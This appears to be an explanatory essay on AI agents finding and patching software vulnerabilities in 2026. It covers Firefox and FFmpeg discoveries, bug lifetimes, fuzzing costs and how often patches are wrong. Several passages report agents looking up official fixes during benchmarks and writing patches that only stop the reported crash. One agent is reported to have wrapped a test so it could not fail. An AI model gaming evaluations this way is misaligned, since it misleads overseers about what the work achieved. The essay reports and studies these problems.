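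A published flaw in the video library FFmpeg shows why reading the code helped. The program counted the pieces of a video frame using a large integer type, but a table stored the same number in a smaller type. The highest value the table could hold meant "no piece here". If a frame had enough pieces to reach that value, the program mistook an empty position for a real piece and wrote outside the buffer. Real videos use only a handful of pieces per frame, so a fuzzer that makes small changes to real videos is very unlikely to approach the limit. A model that reads the two declarations can see the mismatch.

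The other flaw let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The networking code lacked a range check, an omission that was usually harmless by itself. But the code's arithmetic wrapped around for extreme values, so without the check, one number could pass two tests that looked mutually exclusive. Random inputs would rarely pass both.

Reading code can also mislead a model. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a function that converts colours in images. A separate check compares the image's pixel format with the expected colour model, which normally ensures that the number of colour channels is also correct. But the check accepts one wildcard value without comparing anything. An agent that only reads the code may find the logic sensible and declare the function safe, as a human reviewer might.

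Other companies' systems differ mainly in where they start and how they divide the work. OpenAI introduced Aardvark in October 2025 and later renamed it Codex Security. It first describes the threats a project faces, then checks code changes against those threats and tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment. Microsoft's MDASH divides the search among specialized agents that run on several models. Google DeepMind's CodeMender focuses on repair, using debuggers, fuzzers and program analysis to trace a flaw to its cause and test the patch.

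Agents can also search commercial software. Microsoft used Mythos Preview on its own products, and in April 2026 alone the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in the collaboration program SharePoint, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that a later, unreleased model found critical vulnerabilities in widely used browsers and operating systems.

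### What happened at Firefox

Firefox is a useful test because its maintainers were already fuzzing it heavily and judged the results themselves. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but its training data might have contained some of the answers. So the researchers turned to the current version of Firefox, where any vulnerability the model found would be new.

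They started with the JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. After 20 minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Three researchers confirmed the bug and reported it to Mozilla, the organization behind Firefox, with a patch written by Claude. By then, Claude had found 50 more crashing inputs. Mozilla told them to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might be unrelated to security.

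Over two weeks, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and the researchers submitted 112 reports. They found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Most of the fixes reached users in Firefox 148.

Carlini and colleagues later wrote that all 112 reports were true positives, meaning each described a real fault. Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that some of these faults turned out not to matter for security. Mozilla's engineers said that minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the faults, and proposed patches had made them trust the reports.

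Mozilla then built a system of its own. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that only a few months earlier, open-source projects had mostly seen AI-generated security reports as "unwanted slop". Maintainers had to spend time refuting plausible but false reports that took almost no effort to produce. Mozilla's system avoids much of this by writing and running a test for each suspected bug and discarding any that the test fails to reproduce. It runs on top of the company's existing fuzzing equipment, with many agents working on different parts of the code at once. Mozilla connected it to every later stage of the work, from removing duplicate reports to releasing the fixes.

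Firefox's April 2026 releases fixed 423 security bugs, according to daily.dev's summary of Mozilla's account. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, of which 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The rise from 14 high-severity bugs to 180 may not be due entirely to the new model, because Mozilla's engineers know the code far better than outsiders do and had built a system for searching it in parallel. Still, at least 180 more high-severity bugs remained in a heavily fuzzed browser after the first search, so that search had found only a small part of them.

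### Memory-safety errors and logic bugs

Nearly all of these discoveries are memory-safety errors, partly because such errors are easy to confirm. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow from rules that belong to one program. No program should write outside its buffers, so the same sanitizer can check Firefox, FFmpeg and SQLite, regardless of what each is for. But "Every voter can vote only once" is a rule specific to voting software, so no general tool can have it built in.

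The sanitizer also helps the agent during its search. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude works best when it can check its own work with another tool. An agent that suspects an overflow can try inputs until the sanitizer stops the program. If none of them triggers the sanitizer, the agent can drop the idea instead of sending maintainers an unconfirmed report.

Mythos Preview has also found logic bugs, including ways to log in without credentials and weaknesses in popular encryption libraries. The model can often infer from the code that a login function should admit only authorized users. But a sanitizer can't confirm logic bugs, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore lose their nearly perfect way of checking the model's reports.

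A language model can write the oracle itself. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that a piece of code should obey, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. For example, sorting any list should put its items in order. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that reads a function's code and documentation, proposes rules, writes the tests and runs them. The agent then assesses whether each failure is due to the code or the rule, and whether each passing test was checking anything. In one run it noticed that it had wrapped a test in code that caught every error, so the test could not fail. It removed the wrapping and found a bug.

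The agent found that a function in NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical work, sometimes returned negative numbers when it drew random values from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive ones. The program never crashed, but the model knew the relevant rule from mathematics. (It also proposed a fix, which was wrong, and the researchers wrote another.)

The agent produced 984 reports on more than 100 Python packages, covering bugs of all kinds, not only vulnerabilities. The researchers selected 50 reports to check by hand, and judged 56% of them valid and 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. They then had a model score all the reports, and 86% of the highest-scoring ones were valid.

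One false alarm involved a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent assumed that Easter must fall on a Sunday, and found years in which the function returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the Julian calendar, whose dates do not line up with the modern one. The agent had tested the code correctly against a mistaken rule, and a specification for a proof can be mistaken in the same way.

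Keles (2026), in *Ephyra*, reports that agents using a newer property-based testing tool found 535 previously unknown bugs in 26 systems. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, he points out that a tester understands a program less well than its maintainers do, and wonders whether bugs that billions of users have never encountered are important. That is a fair question for ordinary reliability, but rarity is much less reassuring in security, because attackers look for the inputs that ordinary users never produce.

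In December 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of four ways to find logic bugs with language models, covering both historical bugs and new zero-days. The simplest methods worked best. Searching for memory-safety errors had also required little more than a short prompt, so elaborate instructions may no longer help a strong model much. Confirming the results is no easier, though, because someone must still decide what the program was supposed to do.

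### What a finding costs

A thousand runs against OpenBSD cost Anthropic less than $20,000 and turned up the networking flaw and several dozen other findings. If there were 40 findings in all, they cost less than $500 each on average. The run that found the networking flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and turned up several important vulnerabilities, which probably cost more than $1,000 each on average.

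The Firefox search may have been cheaper. Ben Asher and colleagues estimate that finding a vulnerability cost about a tenth as much as writing an exploit for it. They spent about $4,000 on exploits and succeeded twice, or about $2,000 per success, which would very roughly put the cost of finding one vulnerability at $200. Google's accounts of Big Sleep and the OSS-Fuzz harnesses give no costs, and the AI Cyber Challenge's costs per patch are not comparable because they included the repair.

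Anthropic's cost figures leave out the work of checking reports. In the Python study, three experts reviewed each high-priority bug, spending an average of one hour per bug. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, checking one report would cost as much as five average runs on OpenBSD. For memory-safety errors, the sanitizer does much of this checking at almost no cost. Logic bugs are therefore likely to remain more expensive to find, even if a model can propose them at the same cost.

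### Objections to the published results

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that Anthropic presented a selection of its greatest successes and gave no false-alarm rate. Without that rate, readers cannot tell how much work was wasted for each bug found.

Anthropic reported that contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. But these reports had already passed the model's own review, and Anthropic sends people the most serious ones first. The figures are therefore little help in estimating how many bad reports the earlier stages removed, or how many real bugs they removed by mistake.

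The objection is now much weaker for memory-safety errors, because a sanitizer confirms each crash and Mozilla has fixed hundreds of the bugs. Another company, AISLE, which uses AI to search for vulnerabilities, found all 12 that OpenSSL disclosed in its January 2026 release. OpenSSL's maintainers decided which flaws to accept, so AISLE could not have selected the examples to make itself look good. The missing rate still matters for logic bugs, because no tool confirms those reports.

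Critics could also object that Anthropic withheld most of the details. When it announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, and describing the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some reports. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and any change to the document changes the string. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so that anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the report existed in April 2026 and had not been altered since. The hash doesn't show whether the report is correct, so readers can't judge that until they have the document.

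A different objection is that much cheaper models can find the same flaws. AISLE gave small models that anyone can download the vulnerable code from Anthropic's published examples. Several of them detected the flaws, including a serious one in the FreeBSD operating system. The advantage may therefore come less from having the most powerful model than from the system that directs it.

But AISLE had already chosen the code that contained the flaw, whereas Mythos Preview had to search hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel. A program can easily show a cheap model every function in turn, but whether this works depends on how often the model flags safe code. Suppose a system contains 100,000 functions and ten of them are vulnerable. A model that recognizes all ten but also flags 5% of the safe functions would produce about 5,000 false alarms, and something more capable would have to sort through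 them. Theori's RoboDuck used an agent for this. At its rate of about $0.50 per report, investigating all the alarms would cost about $2,500, which is affordable if the agent can tell which ten are real.

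## Why do serious bugs survive for decades in audited code?

Carlini and colleagues report that many of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. Some were in programs that specialists had reviewed and fuzzed for most of that time. But people were finding very old flaws in such programs long before they began using AI to look for them. The table lists five well-known examples.

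| Flaw | Entered the code | Made public | Years hidden | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellshock, in the command shell Bash | 1989 | 2014 | 25 | Stéphane Chazelas |
| OpenBSD's networking code | 1998 | 2026 | 27 | Mythos Preview |
| FFmpeg's H.264 video decoder | 2003 (exploitable from 2010) | 2026 | 16 | Mythos Preview |
| polkit, which manages privileges on Linux | 2009 | 2022 | 12 | Qualys |
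| sudo, which runs commands as another user | 2011 | 2021 | 9 | Qualys |

### Five old flaws

Bash interprets typed commands on most Linux systems. One program can pass another a named piece of text, called an environment variable, and Bash accepted functions this way. It also ran any commands that came after the function. Many web servers copied text from visitors' requests into environment variables, so a visitor could run commands on the server.

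The sudo flaw resembles the one in `store_name`. Sudo copied a command's arguments into a buffer, removing backslashes. If an argument ended in a single backslash, sudo kept copying past the end of the argument and overflowed the buffer. Sudo normally added a second backslash beforehand, which prevented this, but a user could avoid that step by starting the program under its other name, sudoedit. Any local user could exploit the flaw without knowing a password, according to *Baron Samedit* (2021), the advisory from Qualys, the security company that found it. Qualys' *CVE-2021-3156* (2021) adds that sudo was vulnerable in its default configuration. Edge (2021), writing for the Linux news site LWN, thought code inspection or fuzzing might have caught the bug earlier.

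Qualys found the polkit flaw in pkexec, which does much the same job as sudo. Pkexec assumed it would receive at least one argument. If the list of arguments was empty, pkexec read past the end of the list and then wrote to the same place, which held the environment variables. This let any local user take full control of the machine.

The mistake in FFmpeg's table of video pieces dates from 2003, when developers added the H.264 decoder, but it became a vulnerability only when they reorganized the code in 2010. By 2014, Google had been fuzzing FFmpeg for more than two years, first on about 500 processor cores and later on 2,000 (Google, 2014). The fuzzing led to more than a thousand fixes but missed this flaw. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds and would be hard to exploit.

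The missing range check in OpenBSD was in code that lists the gaps in a transmission. An attacker could crash the machine by making OpenBSD attach a new gap to one it had just deleted.

### How long vulnerabilities usually stay hidden

These flaws are famous partly because they are old, so they don't show how long a typical vulnerability lasts. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,914 published vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects written in C and C++. On average, a vulnerability stayed in the code for 1,501 days (about four years) before developers fixed it. The median was 1,078 days (just under three years).

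Vulnerabilities survived on average for about two years in Chromium (the browser on which Chrome is based), three in FFmpeg, almost five in the Linux kernel and seven in OpenSSL. The researchers had reliable records of when 1,171 of the vulnerabilities entered the code, and estimated the rest from the age of the lines that each fix changed. These estimates are often wrong by years for a single vulnerability, but the errors largely cancel out in an average over many.

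The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of vulnerabilities that survive for at least *t* days is

e^(−*t*/1501)

By this formula, about 9% of vulnerabilities last more than ten years. It also implies that developers fix about 22% of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, regardless of age. A flaw that has already survived ten years would therefore last another four years on average, as long as a new one would. The formula fits less well beyond about 14 years, partly because few projects are old enough to contain such flaws.

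The average age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed rose by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them than that they were introducing fewer and clearing a backlog of old ones. In the second case, the shape of the age distribution should have changed, but it remained exponential. The researchers also found that vulnerable code was younger on average than the code around it, so some old code may have become safer.

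Researchers expected fuzzing to shorten the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities in Linux after it came into wide use around 2016, but they found no visible effect. Fuzzing may still have helped, because developers fix many of the bugs it finds before anyone records them as vulnerabilities, so those bugs are missing from the data.

*Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) examined 125,183 bug fixes in the Linux kernel, using developers' notes on which change caused each bug. Bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of about eight months, and 4.2% lasted more than ten years. The average is less than half of the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for Linux, probably because Qu counted bugs of every kind, not just vulnerabilities. Users notice and report many ordinary bugs, but a vulnerability triggered only by unusual input may go unnoticed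 until an attacker looks for it.

Qu also finds that developers caught 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with 54% for 2018 and none for 2010. The 2010 figure is hard to believe. Developers probably didn't yet write the notes regularly, so quick fixes from that time would be missing. The rise since 2018 is more credible, but it will shrink if more bugs from 2022 are found. Both studies leave out undiscovered flaws, so the true lifetimes are probably longer than either average.

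### Why reviewers and fuzzers missed them

Serious bugs can survive in public code when few people keep reading it, and each potential reader can easily suppose that others have checked it. Qu points out that much of Linux's core networking code dates from the mid-2000s, and that few developers actively review it because it is stable. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in 1997 that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which became a common argument for open-source software: anyone can read the code, so somebody should notice each mistake. Access to the code did help in all five cases above, but the argument assumes that people keep reading code that already works. For 30% of the bugs in Qu's data, the person who introduced the bug also fixed it, so knowing the code well may matter as much as the number of readers.

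People can also see a mistake without understanding its consequences. After Qualys published the polkit flaw, a member of a security mailing list pointed out that a 2013 blog post had described the weakness. Its author apparently hadn't realized what an attacker could do with it. Disconnect3d (2022), in *pwnkit*, replied that many other programs handle their arguments in the same incorrect way, although most don't run with special privileges. In 2008, somebody had asked the Linux kernel's developers to stop programs from starting with an empty argument list, but they couldn't agree on a change.

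Fuzzing depends on harnesses rather than on a reader's attention. Most harnesses supply data such as files or messages, while sudo takes its instructions from the command line. In the Linux kernel, bugs lasted an average of 4.2 years in the code for CAN bus, a network used in cars, and 1.4 years in graphics code. Qu thinks the graphics bugs probably had shorter lives because developers fuzz that code more thoroughly.

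It is also hard to tell when fuzzers have covered a piece of code well enough. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe how a researcher fuzzed Linux's USB code and reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017, then found another in 2019. Two other researchers built a fuzzer that imitated USB devices in a different way and found still more.

Even when a harness reaches the faulty code, the input that triggers the fault may be too rare or too long for a fuzzer to find. To trigger the FFmpeg flaw, a single video frame must contain 65,536 pieces. Even at four bytes per piece, the frame would take 262,144 bytes. Fuzzers usually prioritize short inputs because they run faster. Other bugs depend on timing. Race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first, lasted 5.1 years on average in Qu's data, longer than any other type.

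Some bugs survive because testing tools lack an oracle, a check that can identify the faulty behavior. A fuzzer could have triggered Shellshock without reporting it, since Bash neither crashed nor violated memory safety when it ran the extra commands. A Linux firewall bug lasted from 2006 to 2025 for a similar reason. The kernel counts how many of its parts are using an object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. A change intended to fix a different bug sometimes made the kernel add two to the count and later subtract only one, so it never freed the object. This caused no immediate crash, although the kernel could later hang during cleanup. The developer who fixed the bug had to repeat a test for about 20 minutes to reproduce it.

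Finally, later changes to the code can make a correct review out of date. An expert who examined FFmpeg's decoder in 2005 could reasonably have called the mistake harmless. That was no longer true after 2010, but to discover this, someone would have had to examine the old code again together with the new.

### Why each further bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020) found in *Fuzzing* that running more fuzzers to find missed bugs soon becomes extremely expensive. With the same fuzzer and the same amount of time, the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs found.

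In their model, a fuzzer draws inputs at random, and each input has a probability *p*ᵢ of triggering bug *i*. After *n* inputs, the expected number of bugs found is

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose that one input in a million triggers the first bug, one in two million the second, one in four million the third, and so on. If running a million inputs costs $1, finding the first bug will typically cost about $1, the tenth $512 and the twentieth $524,288. Each time the budget doubles, the fuzzer finds about one more bug.

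Böhme and Falk suppose that Google no longer finds bugs by fuzzing for a month on 25,000 machines, but finds five critical ones in a month on 2.5 million. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines should find no more than five others. The attacker would therefore need at least 50 million machines per bug, compared with Google's 500,000.

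Finding the same bugs sooner is much cheaper than finding new ones, because doubling the number of machines halves the time needed. The researchers calculated that 512 machines could find in less than a minute what one machine found in almost six hours. A defender who has spent heavily on fuzzing can't assume that an attacker must spend as much to find any particular bug, especially if the attacker has a better fuzzer.

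The evidence comes from more than four processor-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs with two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL. When the researchers plotted the number of additional discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines, the results usually lay close to a straight line. But they calculated the results for larger numbers of machines rather than running them. They divided the time of each discovery by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines cooperate perfectly. Real machines would do somewhat worse. Most of the measurements are of code coverage, and the researchers could count distinct vulnerabilities only in a set of 25 programs with known flaws.

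The result also depends on a few bugs being easy to trigger and a great many being very hard. If every remaining bug were equally likely to be triggered, a moderate increase in computing would find most of them. Böhme and Falk infer from the straight lines that real bugs differ greatly in how hard they are to trigger.

### Do language models escape the curve?

Böhme and Falk's result applies to one fuzzer that never improves. A better search method changes the probability that each input finds a bug. In the version of `store_name` that checks for a four-byte code, random guessing takes billions of tries, but a model that reads the code can write those four bytes on its first attempt. Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher whom Böhme and Falk quote, said of ordinary fuzzers that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, and that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the work by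 orders of magnitude.

But running the same model repeatedly is also a kind of random sampling. Some bugs will turn up in nearly every run, and others in one run out of a thousand or a million. If these probabilities are as unequal as they are for fuzzers, the formula for *S*(*n*) applies to model runs too, and each further bug will take more runs to find than the last. Anthropic's agents tended to find the same bugs unless each had its own file, as one would expect if some bugs are much easier for the model to find than others. Nobody has yet published a curve for the model like the one Böhme and Falk measured for fuzzers, so we don't know how steep it is.

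Most likely, each better model starts a new curve at a much lower cost. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the rate of discovery stays nearly constant as code ages, and concluded that the order in which people discover a project's vulnerabilities looks random. If some bugs are far harder to find than others, discoveries should instead become rare. Better tools could also explain this steady rate, since new ones keep arriving and a bug that is nearly impossible for one tool to find may be easy for the next.

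FFmpeg's history in 2026 fits this explanation. After Anthropic's search, the security company depthfirst reported 21 more zero-days, some of them 15 to 20 years old, and put its costs at about $1,000, a tenth of what Anthropic had spent. Some of these may have been flaws that Anthropic had found but not yet disclosed. In July, InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) reported that the company JFrog had found PixelSmash, another sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. It is more serious than the H.264 flaw because a crafted video file could let an attacker run code on the victim's computer.

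The totals across many projects are also still growing. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 2 November, the count for all Anthropic models had reached 37,966, according to the company's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate may not hold for the rest, because the firms received the most serious reports first and counted as real some bugs that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

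These figures show that decades of review and fuzzing left tens of thousands of flaws in important software, but they are weaker evidence of how many remain. The total could have risen because Anthropic searched more projects or used better models, even if few flaws are left in the projects it searched first. A better test would be to search the same version of a program repeatedly with the same model and measure how quickly new findings become rare. A stronger model could then search that version again to show how many flaws the first model missed.

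*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that there are always more vulnerabilities to find. It relates this to the proof that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). But a result about every possible program doesn't show that a particular program has endless flaws. The repaired `store_name`, for example, is short enough for a person to check completely. The discoveries of 2026 suggest that many vulnerabilities remain in programs with millions of lines of C, but they don't show how many.

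Developers also keep introducing new bugs. By Qu's count, 60% of the kernel bugs fixed in 2024 and 2025 were less than about two years old. Even if a search found every old bug in Linux, it would have to continue for as long as people changed the code.

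## How often is an automatically written patch wrong?

A patch can stop a reported crash without repairing the flaw behind it. This invented C code reserves memory for a four-byte header and a name of up to 255 bytes (assume that `malloc` always succeeds):

```c
uint8_t total = 4 + name_len;       /* uint8_t holds 0 to 255 */
char *buf = malloc(total);
memcpy(buf + 4, name, name_len);
```

If the name is 255 bytes long, the sum is 259, which is too large for `total` and wraps round to 3. The program then reserves only three bytes for the header and name. Suppose a fuzzer reports the crash and an agent adds `if (name_len == 255) return;`. The reported input is now harmless, but names of 252, 253 or 254 bytes still overflow the buffer because the length calculation is still wrong. The agent could instead reject every name longer than 100 bytes. That would prevent all the overflows, but the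 program would also reject names of 101 to 251 bytes, which it used to handle correctly. A better repair is to store `total` in a larger type.

If the project's tests use only short names, all three patches pass. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests and prevents the known input from causing the failure. A correct patch removes the flaw and leaves intended behaviour unchanged. The patches that reject long names are plausible but incorrect. They overfit, meaning they work only for the tests used to check them.

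### Repair before language models

GenProg, a repair tool from the late 2000s, copied, moved and deleted lines of a program until the program passed its tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs for about $8 each. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined those patches and others from two similar tools. Most of the patches gave wrong outputs on the test cases themselves, but mistakes in the testing scripts had let them through. GenProg had correctly fixed only two of the 105 bugs, so each correct patch cost roughly $200.

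The overwhelming majority of the patches only deleted functionality. The researchers built a tool called Kali that could do nothing but delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the other tools.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured overfitting in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* They used small programs written by students, each with two independent sets of tests. The repair tools built each patch using only one set, and the researchers then ran the finished patch on the other. Patches that passed every test in the first set often failed some in the second.

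Language models did not do well at first either. Meta (2025) reports that an early Google system for repairing crashes found by fuzzing fixed 15% of them. Patches from current agents stop nearly every crash, so researchers now ask how many of those patches are correct.

### How many crash-stopping patches are wrong?

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University test of agents on 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, the researchers ran the agent's patch against the tests that the maintainers had added with the real fix. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests for only about 61% of the bugs.

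One bug was in the programming language PHP. The maintainers corrected the faulty logic, while an AI-style patch raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both versions passed PHP's existing tests, and only the new test distinguished them.

Newer models wrote about as many patches that stopped the crash but failed the maintainers' test as older ones did. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), a Northwestern paper, reports 38 such patches from Claude Sonnet 4.0, 41 from Sonnet 4.5 and 33 from Opus 4.7.

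Some of these patches may have been correct, because tests can also reject good repairs. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file. A smaller benchmark, *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), had five tests that rejected valid fixes. Correcting those tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points.

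Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *PatchBench*, from 213 flaws in C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions running at the time of the crash, so an agent can't find the right place just by reading the crash report.

The compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, passes 14 or fewer function arguments one by one and packs 15 or more into an array. In one situation, a flaw made it use the wrong limit and leave 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read out of bounds.

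The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but other functions that read their arguments the same way could still crash. And if the first argument was an array, mruby unpacked it as though it were the whole list and computed a wrong answer without warning.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, performed best in the benchmark. It stopped 97.2% of the crashes and solved 59.2% of the tasks. Another 81 of its patches stopped the crash but failed other checks. In 41 of them, Codex added an incomplete check near the crash. Other agents made the same mistake about as often, and some removed the code altogether. Buttercup, for example, stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the entire block that extracts information about encrypted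 connections.

When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's success rate rose only slightly, to 61.5%. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved.

These flaws are probably harder to repair than most. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers a broader selection, the 63 flaws planted in DARPA's contest. The team tried ten combinations of agent and model and reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the flaws and the weakest about 36. Claude Code with a 2025 model had correctly repaired 33, so agents had clearly improved.

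The reviewers found 145 patches that were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Most often, in 55 cases, the patch changed the program's normal behaviour. In 38 cases it treated a symptom instead of the cause, and in 28 it contained a check that was too weak. For a flaw modelled on a notorious one in the Java library Log4j, many agents restricted remote lookups to a list of approved protocols, when the correct fix was to disable the lookups.

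The table compares these error rates. Its last row adds two 2025 agents that Zhang and colleagues tested on the same contest flaws.

| Study and agents | What the patches had passed | How the researchers found errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec, Claude Opus 4.7 | Original crashing input | Maintainers' tests | 33% |
| Shen and colleagues, Codex | Original crashing input | Fuzzing, output comparison and project tests | 39% |
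| Team Atlanta, ten combinations | Crashing input and project tests | Human review | 20–40% |
| Zhang and colleagues, two agents from 2025 | Crashing input and project tests | Human review | 38–46% |

The studies used different flaws and different standards, but in all of them at least a fifth of the patches that looked successful were wrong.

Earlier benchmarks could also give agents credit for remembering an answer. Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches on SEC-bench, which uses published flaws, were nearly the same as the developers' own. In PatchBench, they reduced that share to almost zero by moving each flaw into a newer version of the project and rewriting the code around it. Some agents look the answer up instead, as in the Northwestern experiments, where an agent with web access fetched the real fix within its first four actions.

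### 1Password's 26% and Trail of Bits' 86%

The most widely reported figures come from the password-manager company 1Password, which tested only complicated fixes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, chose six serious flaws in open-source software, including one in Chrome and the Linux kernel flaw Copy Fail. The official fix for each involved several files, functions or paths through the code. All six flaws became public between March and May 2026, so the official fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team wanted flaws urgent enough that defenders might ask a language model for a quick fix.

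GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per flaw, using nine prompts in three working environments. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the official fix, leaving 6,080. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the failures.

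| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and preserved behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw in place and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

The last three rows make up the 53.9% that 1Password reported as failures (they add up to slightly less because of rounding). Even in the first two rows, more than a third of the patches were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a Java framework, the models often neutralized certain characters in the user's text before the program evaluated it. The proper repair was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one, because an attacker might find dangerous text that did not use those characters.

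Trail of Bits published a critical reply in September. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarizes its objections. Some prompts specified the wrong fix or barred the agents from testing their work, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw.

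The 86% and the 26% measure different things. A patch counts towards the 86% if one particular attack no longer works. To count towards the 26%, it must close every known route to the flaw, add no new vulnerability and leave the program's other behaviour unchanged. Both patches in the example at the start of this section would count towards the 86%. However, the one that rejects only 255-byte names leaves the flaw in place, and 1Password would put the one that rejects every name over 100 bytes in the second row of its table. Trail of Bits warned that the 86% was far too generous as a measure of full repair.

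A fairer comparison for the 86% is the share of patches that closed every known route, whatever else they did. That share is 48.4%, the sum of the first, second and fourth rows. The gap suggests that many patches blocked the supplied exploit but left another route open. Its exact size means little, though, because Trail of Bits counted a smaller set of patches.

The objection about prompts is harder to assess. 1Password says the clean-fix rate was 31% when the models received only correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong. If so, the bad prompts lowered the overall result by only about five points. But *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, quotes a 65.0% fix rate with correct guidance from the original paper. The two figures may count different patches or different outcomes. The ban on testing could also have lowered the result a good deal,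 since the Northwestern researchers raised success on C and C++ bugs by 20 points just by telling agents how to build and test the code.

The grading was unreliable too. GPT-5.5 and Claude graded their own and each other's patches, and flyingpenguin reports that their grades agreed with the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, 248 patches contained an error that the kernel's maintainers had made in their first repair and corrected one change later. The models were given that first repair as the correct answer, and they caught the error in only 24 of the 248 patches. If the other 224 had all counted as clean fixes, correcting the grades would lower the 26.0% by about 3.7 points. The maintainers' error also shows that experienced people get such repairs wrong. 1Password's study doesn't show whether human programmers would have done better than the models, because it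 didn't have any attempt the same six repairs.

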